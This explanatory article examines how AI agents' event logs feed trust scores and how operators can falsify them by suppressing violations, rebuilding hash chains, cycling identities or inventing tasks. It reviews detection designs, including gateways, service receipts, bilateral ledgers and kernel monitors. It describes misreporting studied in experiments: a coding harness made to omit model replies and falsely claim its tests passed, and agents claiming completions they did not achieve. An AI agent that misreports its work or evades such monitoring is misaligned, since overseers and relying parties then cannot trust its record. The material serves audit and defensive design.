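# Signed event logs as evidence for AI agent trust scores, and how a compromised aggregator can falsify them

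## How an agent's actions become a trust score

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts through tools, such as by sending email, buying goods, or calling other agents to do part of its work. A trust score is a number meant to help others judge how far an agent's past behaviour justifies relying on it. A company can watch its own agents directly, but a shop or marketplace that receives a request from a stranger's agent has to judge that agent by whatever record it can get.

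*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered between late January and mid-May 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents and collecting feedback about them on public blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of the registrations, depending on the blockchain, linked to a valid file with a live service behind it.

### From an action to a decision

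*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) opens with a company's agent renewing a contract with a cloud provider. The company is the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. The provider is the counterparty, the party that receives the action. The provider sees an authenticated request and the request's effect on its own systems, but not the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether text the agent read along the way changed the task. The company can send the provider its log of what happened, but the company controls that log.

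For the renewal to count towards a score, someone must record it as an event, which describes one action or outcome and states who did it and when. It helps to include more fields, and *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes adding the method used to check the outcome, a rank for how informative and hard to fool that method is (expert review above automated tests, and automated tests above a code scan), and any later disputes or reversals.

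The event then enters a log, and a log operator stores the log and answers queries about it. Ideally the log is append-only, meaning writers can add entries but nobody can change or remove one without detection. An aggregator, the analytics service that computes scores, reads the agent's events, applies a formula to them and signs the resulting score. The score is therefore a derived record. Finally, a relying party uses the score to decide whether to deal with the agent.

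That decision often has more than two possible outcomes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that whoever assigns the work sets for the context. Agents with low standing face compulsory oversight and caps on transaction value, while those with high standing work with little intervention. In Chishti and colleagues' design, reputation also governs access to data and tools. A month after the renewal, the event is one of perhaps a thousand behind a single score, and a marketplace that has never dealt with the cloud provider acts on that score.

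### Who gains from a false score

A good score is worth money to the operator whose agent holds it, so the prospect of losing it gives operators a reason both to behave well and to cheat. Other parties along the chain are also tempted to cheat.

| Party | Possible gain from a false score | What the others take on its word |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Admission, larger transactions, less oversight | That the events it reports happened, and that it reported all of them |
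| Counterparty | A fee or favour for a good report; damage to a rival's agent from a bad one | That the outcome was as it describes |
| Log operator | Payment or continued business from an operator | That every reader gets the same, whole log |
| Aggregator | Fees from operators whose agents score well | That it read all the relevant events and applied the published formula |
| Relying party | Commission on the business of agents it should have refused | That it applies its announced threshold to everyone |

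Most relying parties want an accurate score because they bear the loss when a bad agent gets in. A marketplace that earns its money from commissions is a partial exception. The counterparty often sees the outcome best, which makes it worth bribing. Chishti and colleagues warn that agents and the verifiers who assess their work can similarly coordinate false approvals, and they call for verifiers to be assigned at random.

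One organisation can fill several of these roles, and Li and Xia point out that this changes how much independence a relying party can get. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes open-source governance software that records an agent's events, scores the agent and protects the log with a secret key held by the operator. The design explicitly assumes that the operator is trusted. This matters little in Quadri's worked example, where a bank supervises its own loan-processing agents. But for an outsider deciding whether to admit the bank's agent, most of the problem is whether the bank can be trusted, which the design takes for granted.

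### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools provide most of the protection for events and scores. The first is a hash function, which takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, changing one byte gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Someone who keeps only a document's hash can therefore check later whether the document has changed.

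*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies this to agents. Before an agent runs, the paper's system hashes the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and compares the result with the hash of the approved prompt, so an edited prompt fails the comparison.

A hash depends on an event's bytes, not its meaning, so everyone has to write the event in exactly the same form before hashing it. Quadri points out that if software quietly converts a date to text before hashing, the date and matching text get the same hash, and an attacker can swap one for the other unnoticed. KYA labels such values with their type to prevent this.

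Hashes can also link entries together. If each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, changing an old entry breaks the links after it. Merkle trees, which arrange the hashes in a tree, make checking a long log much faster.

A digital signature is made with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly the bytes being checked. Nguyen and Husain derive an agent's identifier from the hash of its public key, so an attacker cannot simply claim another agent's identifier and sign with a different key.

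KYA's log instead uses an HMAC, which is a hash with a secret key mixed in. The same key produces and checks the value, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. Quadri lists tampering by a compromised operator among the threats the chain detects, which holds for a database administrator without the key. But an operator with the key can alter an entry, recompute everything after it, and hand over a log that passes every check. Quadri names the single key as a limitation and leaves verification by several parties to future work.

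According to Li and Xia, a valid signature establishes neither that an event is true nor that the evidence is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explains that the system can protect entries made before an attacker takes over the machine on which the agent runs, but cannot guarantee the truth of later ones. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds that omitting an action leaves the submitted entries and their signatures intact.

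### What scoring formulas look like

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, rate an agent from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of a recorded task and take a weighted sum:

- 0.15 each for instruction integrity (whether the prompt that reached the model still carried the user's intent) and tool correctness (whether the tools returned the right data)
- 0.10 each for planning, choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, and alignment, meaning the soundness of the model's safety reasoning
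- 0.08 each for memory, faithfulness to what the tools returned, and security
- 0.06 for execution integrity, which falls when the agent departs from the expected course

With a plain weighted sum, an agent that scored 100 on nine aspects and 0 on security would still get a total of 92. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total at 30 if security, faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below. The two aspects with the largest weights do not trigger the cap, so on the formula alone an agent with 0 for instruction integrity could still reach 85.

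The cap also applies only within a single task. Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks, and GPT-5 hit the cap of 30 twice, once on an email task with hidden malicious instructions and once on an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules. It scored 90 or more on the other seven, for a mean of 80.6. A relying party that looked only at the mean and set a threshold of 80 would accept GPT-5 despite its two critical failures. The results are more useful for seeing how the formula behaves than for ranking the models, because each model tried each task only once and the judge of every run, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the models tested and came first.

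Quadri's formula counts only bad signs, so a higher figure is worse. KYA watches for signals such as a call to a tool outside the agent's approved list, an attempt to reach another customer's data, or a leak of protected information. Over a window of 24 hours by default, it computes:

rogue score = min(50, Σ w × log₂(1 + c))

Here c is the number of times one kind of signal occurred, w is the weight of that kind, and the sum runs over all kinds. The logarithm makes each repeat add less than the one before, so one occurrence contributes w, three contribute 2w and seven contribute 3w. KYA then adds the result to a separate risk score for the agent's configuration and caps the total at 100.

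The formula is meant to penalize variety more than volume. Quadri writes that one forbidden tool call plus one data leak should count as more suspicious than ten forbidden tool calls. The formula alone does not ensure this. With equal weights, the mixed pair comes to 2 and the ten calls come to log₂ 11, or about 3.5. The mixed pair counts as more suspicious only if a leak weighs at least roughly two and a half times as much as a forbidden call.

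The formula also gives no credit for what the agent did right, so seven forbidden calls weigh the same whether the agent made ten calls that day or ten thousand. These calls stop counting after 24 hours. KYA keeps a separate trust counter that violations affect for longer. It starts at 50, loses 3 points for a forbidden tool call, 10 for a data leak and 15 for an attempt to access another customer's data, and recovers gradually.

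The weights in both systems are provisional. Nag and colleagues have not yet calibrated theirs. Quadri's come from expert judgement, published governance literature and attack exercises, and have not been calibrated against real incidents. An aggregator can therefore apply either formula correctly and still publish a score that predicts little.

### Ratings, identity checks and tests

AgentAudit produces a test score, because its input comes from staged tasks in simulated surroundings with known right answers, even though that input looks like a behaviour log. Such scores can be unreliable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rechecked 84 passes that five agent configurations had earned on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Only 22.6% cleared all four checks, which looked for problems such as a pass with no traceable computation behind it, a false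 claim of completion, or a result that changed over repeated runs. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes held up when rechecked. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that a benchmark shows what an agent achieved, but only logs show how and why.

Identity checks have a narrower purpose. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) specifies a registry that verifies who controls an internet domain and ties the agent's certificates to it. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* directory lists agents with this kind of identity. It shows visitors which domain an agent is tied to, but not how the agent has behaved.

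A stable identity can also hide a change of model. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attackers swapped the model behind an agent while its key and certificate stayed the same. The system stopped none of the swaps until it began comparing the running model with the approved one, and then it stopped them all. If a trust score were tied only to the key, the new model would inherit the score the old model had earned.

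Ratings are opinions that clients submit. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from rating it, but an owner can act through other accounts. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as Sybils, meaning coordinated accounts that pose as independent people. Without the flagged feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, had no valid rating left. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that if an agent that buys things on its own turns such a score directly into a payment decision, nothing in the reputation system limits how much it can lose.

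Recorded behaviour is better evidence in one respect, because an event refers to something specific that happened, and the counterparty may also have a record of it. However, *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Chishti and colleagues imagine one agent with 500 debugging tasks and a 92% success rate, and another with 50 debugging tasks and 30 expert-reviewed security audits. The second agent is the better choice for a new security audit, but a single overall score would favour the first.

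### A worked example

A much simpler, hypothetical formula is enough to follow a score through the rest of the chain. In this example, an agent has 1,000 logged tasks, of which it completed 940, failed 50 and broke a policy in 10.

score = 100 × completed / total − 2 × violations = 94 − 20 = 74

A marketplace admits agents that score at least 80, so it turns this one away.

A failed task lowers the score by 0.1 points, while a violation lowers it by 2.1 because the agent loses the 0.1 points for completion and also receives a 2-point penalty. The ten violations among the thousand entries therefore account for 21 of the 26 missing points.

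Future good behaviour will not repair the score either. The penalty stays at 20, and the completion rate can approach 100% but never reach it with 60 uncompleted tasks on the record, so the agent remains below 80 however many more tasks it completes. A sensible scheme would let old violations fade, or weigh them against the amount of work done. Under this scheme, the agent can get into the marketplace only if the operator starts again with a new identity or somebody changes the record or the computation.

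## Why a record that can be suppressed proves little about behaviour

The operator in the worked example needs 80 points and has 74. It can close the gap by keeping three of the ten violations out of the log. The agent then has 940 completions in 997 tasks and seven violations, so its score is 94.3 − 14 = 80.3. If the operator leaves out all ten, the score is 94.9. The operator forges nothing in either case, since every remaining entry describes something that happened and carries a valid signature.

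Such a log has integrity, because nobody has altered, removed or reordered its entries since they were added, but it lacks completeness, because some events that should have been recorded were not. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites the financial auditing standard ISA 315, which makes a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the books contain every event). Auditors test completeness by taking evidence from outside the books, such as confirmations from third parties, and checking that each item appears in the books.

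An operator can suppress an event by deleting it from the log or by never recording it, and cryptography helps only against deletion. A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's size and a hash covering its contents. If an outsider holds one, a log with a deleted entry will no longer match it. If no outsider does, the operator can delete an entry and rebuild the chain unnoticed, as with KYA's log. Chishti and colleagues warn that signed logs are authentic but do not resist censorship or selective deletion by whoever runs them. They propose storing commitments to the evidence on a blockchain that no participant controls alone.

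Anchoring records on a blockchain protects only the records that reach it. Brömme (2026) notes in the working paper *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that an operator can choose to anchor only the harmless records, and that an anchored record can still omit a suppressed event.

### What an auditor can conclude from an operator's own log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this limit into a proof. Its running example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment, meaning a permission that names the recipient and the file and that a person approved before sending. The firm claims that every such email in March met the policy, and an auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

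- Contradicted: the records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy.
- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

In one version of the case, the mail gateway logged the delivery of an email, the agent's log records sending it, and the authorization server's complete log for the period contains no grant for it. That single email contradicts the claim about March. In another version, the agent's signed and hash-chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway logged four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor cannot tell which happened,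 so the verdict on that email is undecidable.

The proofs assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes and signs its own records, and that it may omit actions but never invents them. They also assume that independent writers, such as a gateway that other people run, accurately record whatever passes through them. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is sound if an auditor who follows it never declares a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted.

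Suppose the same records could exist whether a claim about an agent's behaviour is true or false. An auditor who applies a fixed rule to those records must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

Corollary 1 applies this to an auditor who reads only the operator's log, or reads independent records that a violation could bypass. Suppose this auditor declares the claim supported. If the claim is false, the verdict is wrong. If it is true, consider the same history with one violating action added, which the operator leaves out of its log. The claim is now false, but the auditor reads the same records and so reaches the same verdict. No sound rule therefore allows this auditor to declare the claim supported.

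In Corollary 3, the auditor has signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints, all computed over the entries the operator submitted. In the world with the extra violation, the operator submits the same entries, so every signature still verifies, every link in the chain holds, and the checkpoint matches. These checks therefore don't help the auditor, and even unbreakable cryptography wouldn't, because the operator doesn't need to break it to hide the violation.

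One authenticated violation can therefore refute a claim about all of an agent's actions, but supporting the claim requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared. Refutation still depends on the outside record being accurate. A rival could get an honest operator condemned by inventing a delivery, though the model assumes this doesn't happen. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must also be complete. In a third version of the firm's case, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor cannot call the missing grant a violation.

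Trust scores have this problem too, because a violation count or a completion rate is a claim about all the agent's actions. If an operator selectively suppresses the entries that could refute that claim, the remaining entries cannot establish it.

### A hash chain that passed 28 false logs

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* did not test its method, but it cites an experiment that shows the gap in running software. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an AI model as an agent, call tools for it and record what happened. They gave one coding harness, aider, a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence at the end claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed.

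The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also kept a separate log, outside the harness, of the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They compared the two logs for messages that appeared in only one of them, which exposed all 28 falsehoods.

The chain was certain to detect none of the falsified entries, because a chain computed over false entries is still valid. The outside log's perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems, since Dai and colleagues knew what they had falsified, and they call this the easiest of their tests. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the logs existed and then altered 66 of the logs. The comparison detected 64 of the altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

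Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for having the outside log. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether each log was a faithful account of its run. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell logs with an omission from honest ones. Sonnet 5 did flag all 14 logs with the invented sentence, which reported a test run that appeared nowhere else in the log. A clean omission leaves no such inconsistency to find.

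Logs also lose events when nobody is trying to cheat. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

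The experiment covers coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the 28 falsified runs all used one harness in which the model replies only once. More importantly for trust scores, Dai and colleagues treat the harness as the adversary and assume that whoever runs the test environment is honest. With a trust score, the operator is the one with something to gain. A log on the operator's own servers would be outside the harness but still under the operator's control. Dai and colleagues partially address this for one set of runs, where the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls matched their log byte for byte.

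### How much a clean record is worth

Soundness allows no errors, but a marketplace can usually tolerate a few. Its operators still need to know how much a clean record should change the odds that an agent is good. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the record if the agent is good divided by the probability of seeing it if the agent is bad. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

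Suppose a good agent never violates policy and a bad one violates it in 1% of its tasks, with each task independent of the others. The bad agent completes 1,000 tasks without a violation with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, while the good agent always does. A complete, clean record of 1,000 tasks therefore favours the good agent by about 23,000 to 1.

Now suppose that, with probability s, the bad agent's operator is able to erase every violation. The bad agent then shows a clean record if its operator can erase, or if it happens to commit no violations in n tasks:

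P(clean record | bad agent) = s + (1 − s) × 0.99^n

likelihood ratio = 1 / [s + (1 − s) × 0.99^n]

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as the log grows, but s stays constant, so the ratio can never exceed 1/s.

| Clean tasks | No erasure | s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 20 | 17 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 152 | 61 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
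| 1,000 | 23,000 | 99.6 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

If the chance of erasure is 10%, the first 500 tasks give nearly all the evidence the log can provide. Another million clean tasks would not raise the ratio above 10, but halving the chance of erasure would raise its maximum to 20.

The ceiling holds only if the operator erases either every violation or none. If it instead erases each violation independently with probability 90%, the bad agent's visible violation rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. A clean record of 1,000 tasks then favours the good agent by only 2.7 to 1, but a clean record of 10,000 tasks favours it by about 22,000 to 1. A long enough clean record is therefore still strong evidence when the operator misses some violations at random. An operator that controls its own log is closer to the all-or-nothing case, because it can search for violations before anyone else reads the entries.

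### Choosing which results to show

AI developers have already had a chance to show only their better results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Meta then published one of the 27, which took second place, according to the conference version of the paper.

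Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. The highest score among several versions of a model is therefore higher, on average, than the score of a single version, even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

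The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulation, giving the advantage as about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in. It adds that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that finding the best version is a good use of a leaderboard.

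LMArena also points out that the scores of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error, but a company that publishes the higher score benefits from that error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, choosing the best of 27 identical copies would add roughly 20 points on average. More votes would shrink both the margins and this gain, so LMArena's lower figure for 3,000 votes is plausible. LMArena has an interest in the outcome, and so do the critics, several of whom work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

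Some of the rules have since changed. Under the policy that Arena, as the site is now called, updated in April 2026, a privately tested model's score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins. These rules address lucky scores well, because the new votes arrive after the company has made its choice and the company cannot withhold them. But developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently.

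An operator can make the same kind of choice with agents, without deleting any events. Suppose it runs the bad agent under five identities for 100 tasks each. Each identity has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one is clean is about 90%. The operator then presents a clean identity, with a complete and truthful log, and retires the other four. A long record does help here, because an operator would need thousands of identities for a good chance of one clean run of 1,000 tasks.

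Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe the equivalent problem in research, where an author runs an experiment many times and submits a signed record of the best run. Their system registers every run with an outside service, including failed and interrupted ones, so readers can see how many there were, but it cannot count runs made without the monitoring software. For agents, the corresponding measure would be to tie every identity to its operator and publish all of an operator's identities, including abandoned ones.

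### Is a partial log better than none?

For some purposes, a partial log is still better than no log. A violation that the operator failed to suppress counts in full. If counterparties confirm 900 completed tasks, the agent completed at least 900, whatever else was suppressed. A signed log also commits the operator to a version of events, which a later outside record can show to be incomplete. Dai and colleagues discovered SWE-agent's missing tool calls in this way.

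A score mostly depends on rates and on claims of the form "never" or "at most", and a partial log can do harm when it is used to support them. Suppose one in five agents in a marketplace is bad, and the operators of half the bad agents can erase violations. A clean record of 1,000 tasks should lower the marketplace's estimate of the chance that an agent is bad from one in five to about one in nine. If the marketplace assumes that the log is complete, it will estimate one in 93,000. A marketplace that drops its transaction limits because of that figure is worse off than one that has no logs and keeps its limits.

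A clean log can be a bad sign. Suppose good agents violate policy in 0.1% of tasks and their operators report every violation. Only 37% of these agents will have a clean record after 1,000 tasks. If half of the bad agents' operators erase violations, at least 50% of bad agents will have a clean record. A clean record then makes it somewhat more likely that the agent is bad. A relying party that knew all these rates could still learn from the log by counting a clean record against the agent. In practice, it does not know how many operators erase violations, and a scoring formula that rewards clean records will lead more of them to do so.

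The relying party can do better if it learns how many events to expect. Brömme proposes a coverage ratio:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should be on record, and M is the number of those that have a valid record. Someone other than the operator has to supply N, for instance from the log of a gateway that the agent's calls must pass through. If N came from the operator's log, any missing events would be absent from both M and N, and C would always look perfect. Brömme has not tested the measure and stresses that even a ratio of 1 does not prove completeness, because N may omit events that the outside source did not capture.

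A ratio slightly below 1 can also be misleading, because the missing events are unlikely to be a random sample. The operator in the worked example needed to suppress only three of 1,000 events to get its agent admitted, which would leave coverage at 99.7%.

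## Capturing events so that no single party can leave them out

Those three violations will stay on the record only if someone other than the operator writes them down or the agent cannot act until an entry exists. A log is non-suppressible if no single party, including the agent's operator, can keep an unfavourable event out of it. Designs that aim for this differ in who writes the entry and when, but in each one somebody could still prevent the entry.

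### A gateway that records before it acts

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, places a gateway between the agent and every tool it can call. The agent can only propose an action. A policy program then checks six conditions, including whether the agent has permission and whether the action would complete a forbidden combination with earlier ones, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. Another condition is that the evidence store responds; if it does not, the gateway denies the action. Before the gateway lets an action run, it writes an entry with the action, its parameters, the agent's identity and the decision.

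If software acts first and records afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves an action with no entry. With commit-before-execution, the same crash leaves an entry for an action that never ran, which is much easier to clear up later. However, the entry cannot contain the outcome. It shows that the gateway let the agent send a payment, not whether the payment arrived. A formula that counts completions and failures therefore needs a second entry after the action, which a crash can still lose.

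Muruaga measured a delay of at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of decisions. That figure excludes the time to write to the evidence store, which every action has to wait for.

Muruaga concludes that every executed action has evidence. This holds against an attacker who controls the agent, but Muruaga assumes that nobody compromises the gateway, the policy program, the store or the keys. In the company deployments Muruaga describes, these are all part of the company's own infrastructure. An operator could hide actions by giving its agent credentials to access a service without going through the gateway. If it controlled the store and no outsider held the latest hash, it could also delete the newest entries, because removing entries from the end of a hash chain breaks no link.

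The design therefore protects an operator from its agent. It protects outsiders only if someone independent runs the gateway and the store, and services refuse calls that bypass the gateway.

### A receipt from the service that took the call

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which services record the calls that agents make to them. An agent presents a signed authorization token with each call. The service checks the token, carries out or refuses the request, and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied. It encrypts these details with a public key that belongs to the agent's owner, signs the result with its own key, and submits it to a public log that independent witnesses also sign.

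The operator cannot forge such a receipt, or withhold it once the service has the request. But the service can decline to write one. It also writes the receipt only after acting, and Figuera suggests submitting receipts in the background so that the agent does not have to wait. A crash after the action but before the submission can therefore lose the event.

The log operator can withhold receipts too. An owner retrieves them by querying the log for every entry that contains a particular token's hash. If twenty exist and the log operator returns ten, all ten pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies: the log operator can sign a statement that its answer is complete, services can submit each receipt to several logs, or the owner can download the whole log and search it. The first version of Sello guarantees none of them.

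Sello is meant for an owner who distrusts the company hosting the agent, and only the owner can read the receipts. This creates another problem for trust scores, because an owner who wants a good score can decrypt the favourable receipts for the aggregator and withhold the rest. The unencrypted part of each receipt limits this somewhat, since it contains the signing key and the hash of the token. An aggregator that knows the token can count the receipts under it and ask for any that the owner withheld, but it cannot tell how many other tokens the same agent has used.

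Receipts are more informative when compared with a gateway's log. A gateway entry without a receipt could mean a crash or a service that does not sign receipts. A valid receipt without a gateway entry is more serious, because it suggests that the agent reached the service by another route or that somebody removed the entry. Figuera proposes a similar comparison between receipts and the agent's own account of its actions.

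### Half-blocks held by both sides

TrustChain divides the work between the two parties. Each participant keeps its own numbered, hash-linked chain, and an interaction adds one half-block to each chain. Iftode (2026), in *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol*, a draft that extends an earlier specification, sets out the steps:

1. The agent's side writes a proposal with its next sequence number, the hash of its previous block, the counterparty's public key and a description of the transaction. It signs and stores the proposal.
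2. The counterparty checks and stores the proposal, then writes an agreement in its own chain. The agreement points to the proposal's number and repeats its description exactly.
3. The agent's side checks that the two halves match and stores the agreement.

In the recommended setup, a small proxy running beside the agent writes the proposal before forwarding the agent's request. Either party can still refuse to write its half, but neither can delete the other's copy.

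Suppose entry 42 in an agent's log records a call to a shop, and entry 43 records a later call to a bank. The operator wants to remove entry 42.

| What the operator does | What reveals it | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 42 and leaves the rest alone | The numbers jump from 41 to 43, and the hash link in 43 has no match | Anyone who reads the agent's chain |
| Removes 42, then renumbers and re-signs everything after it | The shop and the bank hold signed blocks that conflict with the new ones | The shop, the bank, and anyone who compares their copies with the agent's chain |
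| Shows only the first 41 entries | The shop's half-block points to a 42nd | The shop, and anyone who reads its chain |
| Agrees with the shop beforehand that neither will write anything | Nothing | Nobody else |

A gap produces only a warning, because blocks can arrive out of order while a reader is still collecting the chain. It does lower the agent's trust score, but the size of the drop depends on where the gap falls, because Iftode measures a chain's integrity as the share of it that comes before the first fault. In a chain of 1,000 entries, removing the 42nd lowers this figure to about 4%, while removing the 990th lowers it only to about 99%. An operator can therefore hide a recent violation with little effect on the agent's score.

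Renumbering is riskier because two different blocks with the same key and number count as fraud, and recorded fraud sets the trust score to zero. But someone has to compare the two blocks to detect it. A marketplace that reads only the agent's rewritten chain finds an unbroken sequence with no mention of the shop, so it has no reason to ask the shop for its copy. The check works much better if an aggregator routinely collects the counterparties' chains too.

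If neither side records an event, neither uses a sequence number for it, so their chains have no gap. Iftode acknowledges that an action nobody recorded leaves no trace. If the event was recorded and the agent has since dealt with the bank, the bank holds a half-block that contains the hash of the original entry 42. The bank cannot work out from the hash what happened at the shop, but it can show that the agent's chain has changed. To hide the event at that point, the operator needs the cooperation of the shop and everyone who holds a later block.

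The format is also weak for scoring because the proxy writes the proposal before the outcome exists, and the format doesn't allow the agreement to change the description. The pair therefore proves that two parties dealt with each other, but not how it went. To report a violation, the shop would have to write a new proposal, which the agent's operator has little reason to countersign. Without that signature, the complaint would sit in the shop's chain with no matching agreement.

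Iftode's trust formula would not count the complaint against the agent either, because it has no term for outcomes. It multiplies measures of the agent's connections, the integrity of its chain and the number of its partners. Each half-block adds weight to the link between two parties, so the shop's complaint could even raise the agent's score.

Many actions have no counterparty that uses the protocol. For these, the agent's side writes an "audit block", which it alone signs and can later rewrite. Iftode recommends depositing the latest hash with an outside service every 100 blocks or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The operator can still rewrite whatever it has added since the last deposit, and it can omit an event.

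### Monitoring from the operating system

A program must go through the operating system's kernel, the core software that controls the machine, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. A monitor in the kernel can record these requests as they happen, even if the agent's own logs omit them. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes this monitoring as the lowest of three layers in MolTrust, a trust service for agents that Kroehl's company runs. MolTrust uses the monitoring tool Falco, which collects events through eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel.

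This kind of capture covers actions that no outside service would write a receipt for, such as an agent reading private files on the machine where it runs. But the entries can be hard to interpret and can lack details that a scoring formula requires. For example, a monitor may record that the agent's process sent 40 kilobytes to a particular address, while encryption hides whether the data was an invoice or a customer list.

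The agent's process cannot suppress the entry, but whoever administers the machine can turn off the monitor. Kroehl acknowledges that a compromised machine, or a container with special privileges, can evade it. Figuera describes a related system, Zhang's PunkGo, which keeps a kernel-level log on the owner's hardware. An owner can use that log to check an agent, but it is poorly suited to outsiders who want to check the owner.

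### Invented events

Preventing omissions does not prevent fabrication. In the worked example, fictitious completed tasks alone cannot get the agent into the marketplace, but they reduce the number of violations the operator has to hide. If the operator hides two violations instead of three, it can reach a score of exactly 80 (a 96% completion rate minus a penalty of 16) by adding 452 fictitious tasks. If it hides only one, it needs 1,951 of them.

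Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, consider a marketplace where the callers of agents regularly report totals, such as the number of calls they made and how many succeeded. They identify four threats:

- Success inflation: a caller reports more successes than it observed.
- Failure suppression: a caller hides errors or harmful outcomes, which raises the average.
- Usage pumping: a group of agents call one another repeatedly to build up volume without doing useful work.
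- Identity churn: an agent that has incurred a penalty comes back under a new identity.

Under one proposal, callers sign their reports, and the agents they call can choose to publish how many calls they received. Comparing the two counts can expose missing or invented calls, but not a failure that the caller reports as a success, because the called agent doesn't report outcomes. The comparison also misses usage pumping, where both sides publish the same inflated count. The marketplace treats a missing report as zero calls, so a caller can hide a bad day by not reporting it if the called agent publishes no count.

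Random audits are meant to catch some of the rest. The suggested rate is 1% to 5% of all combinations of caller, agent and task in each reporting period. With daily reports, a caller that misreports one combination for 30 days has a 26% chance of being audited at least once at the 1% rate, and a 79% chance at the 5% rate. A single false report has at most a 5% chance of being audited. Even if an audit takes place, the falsehood is difficult to find if both parties keep matching false logs.

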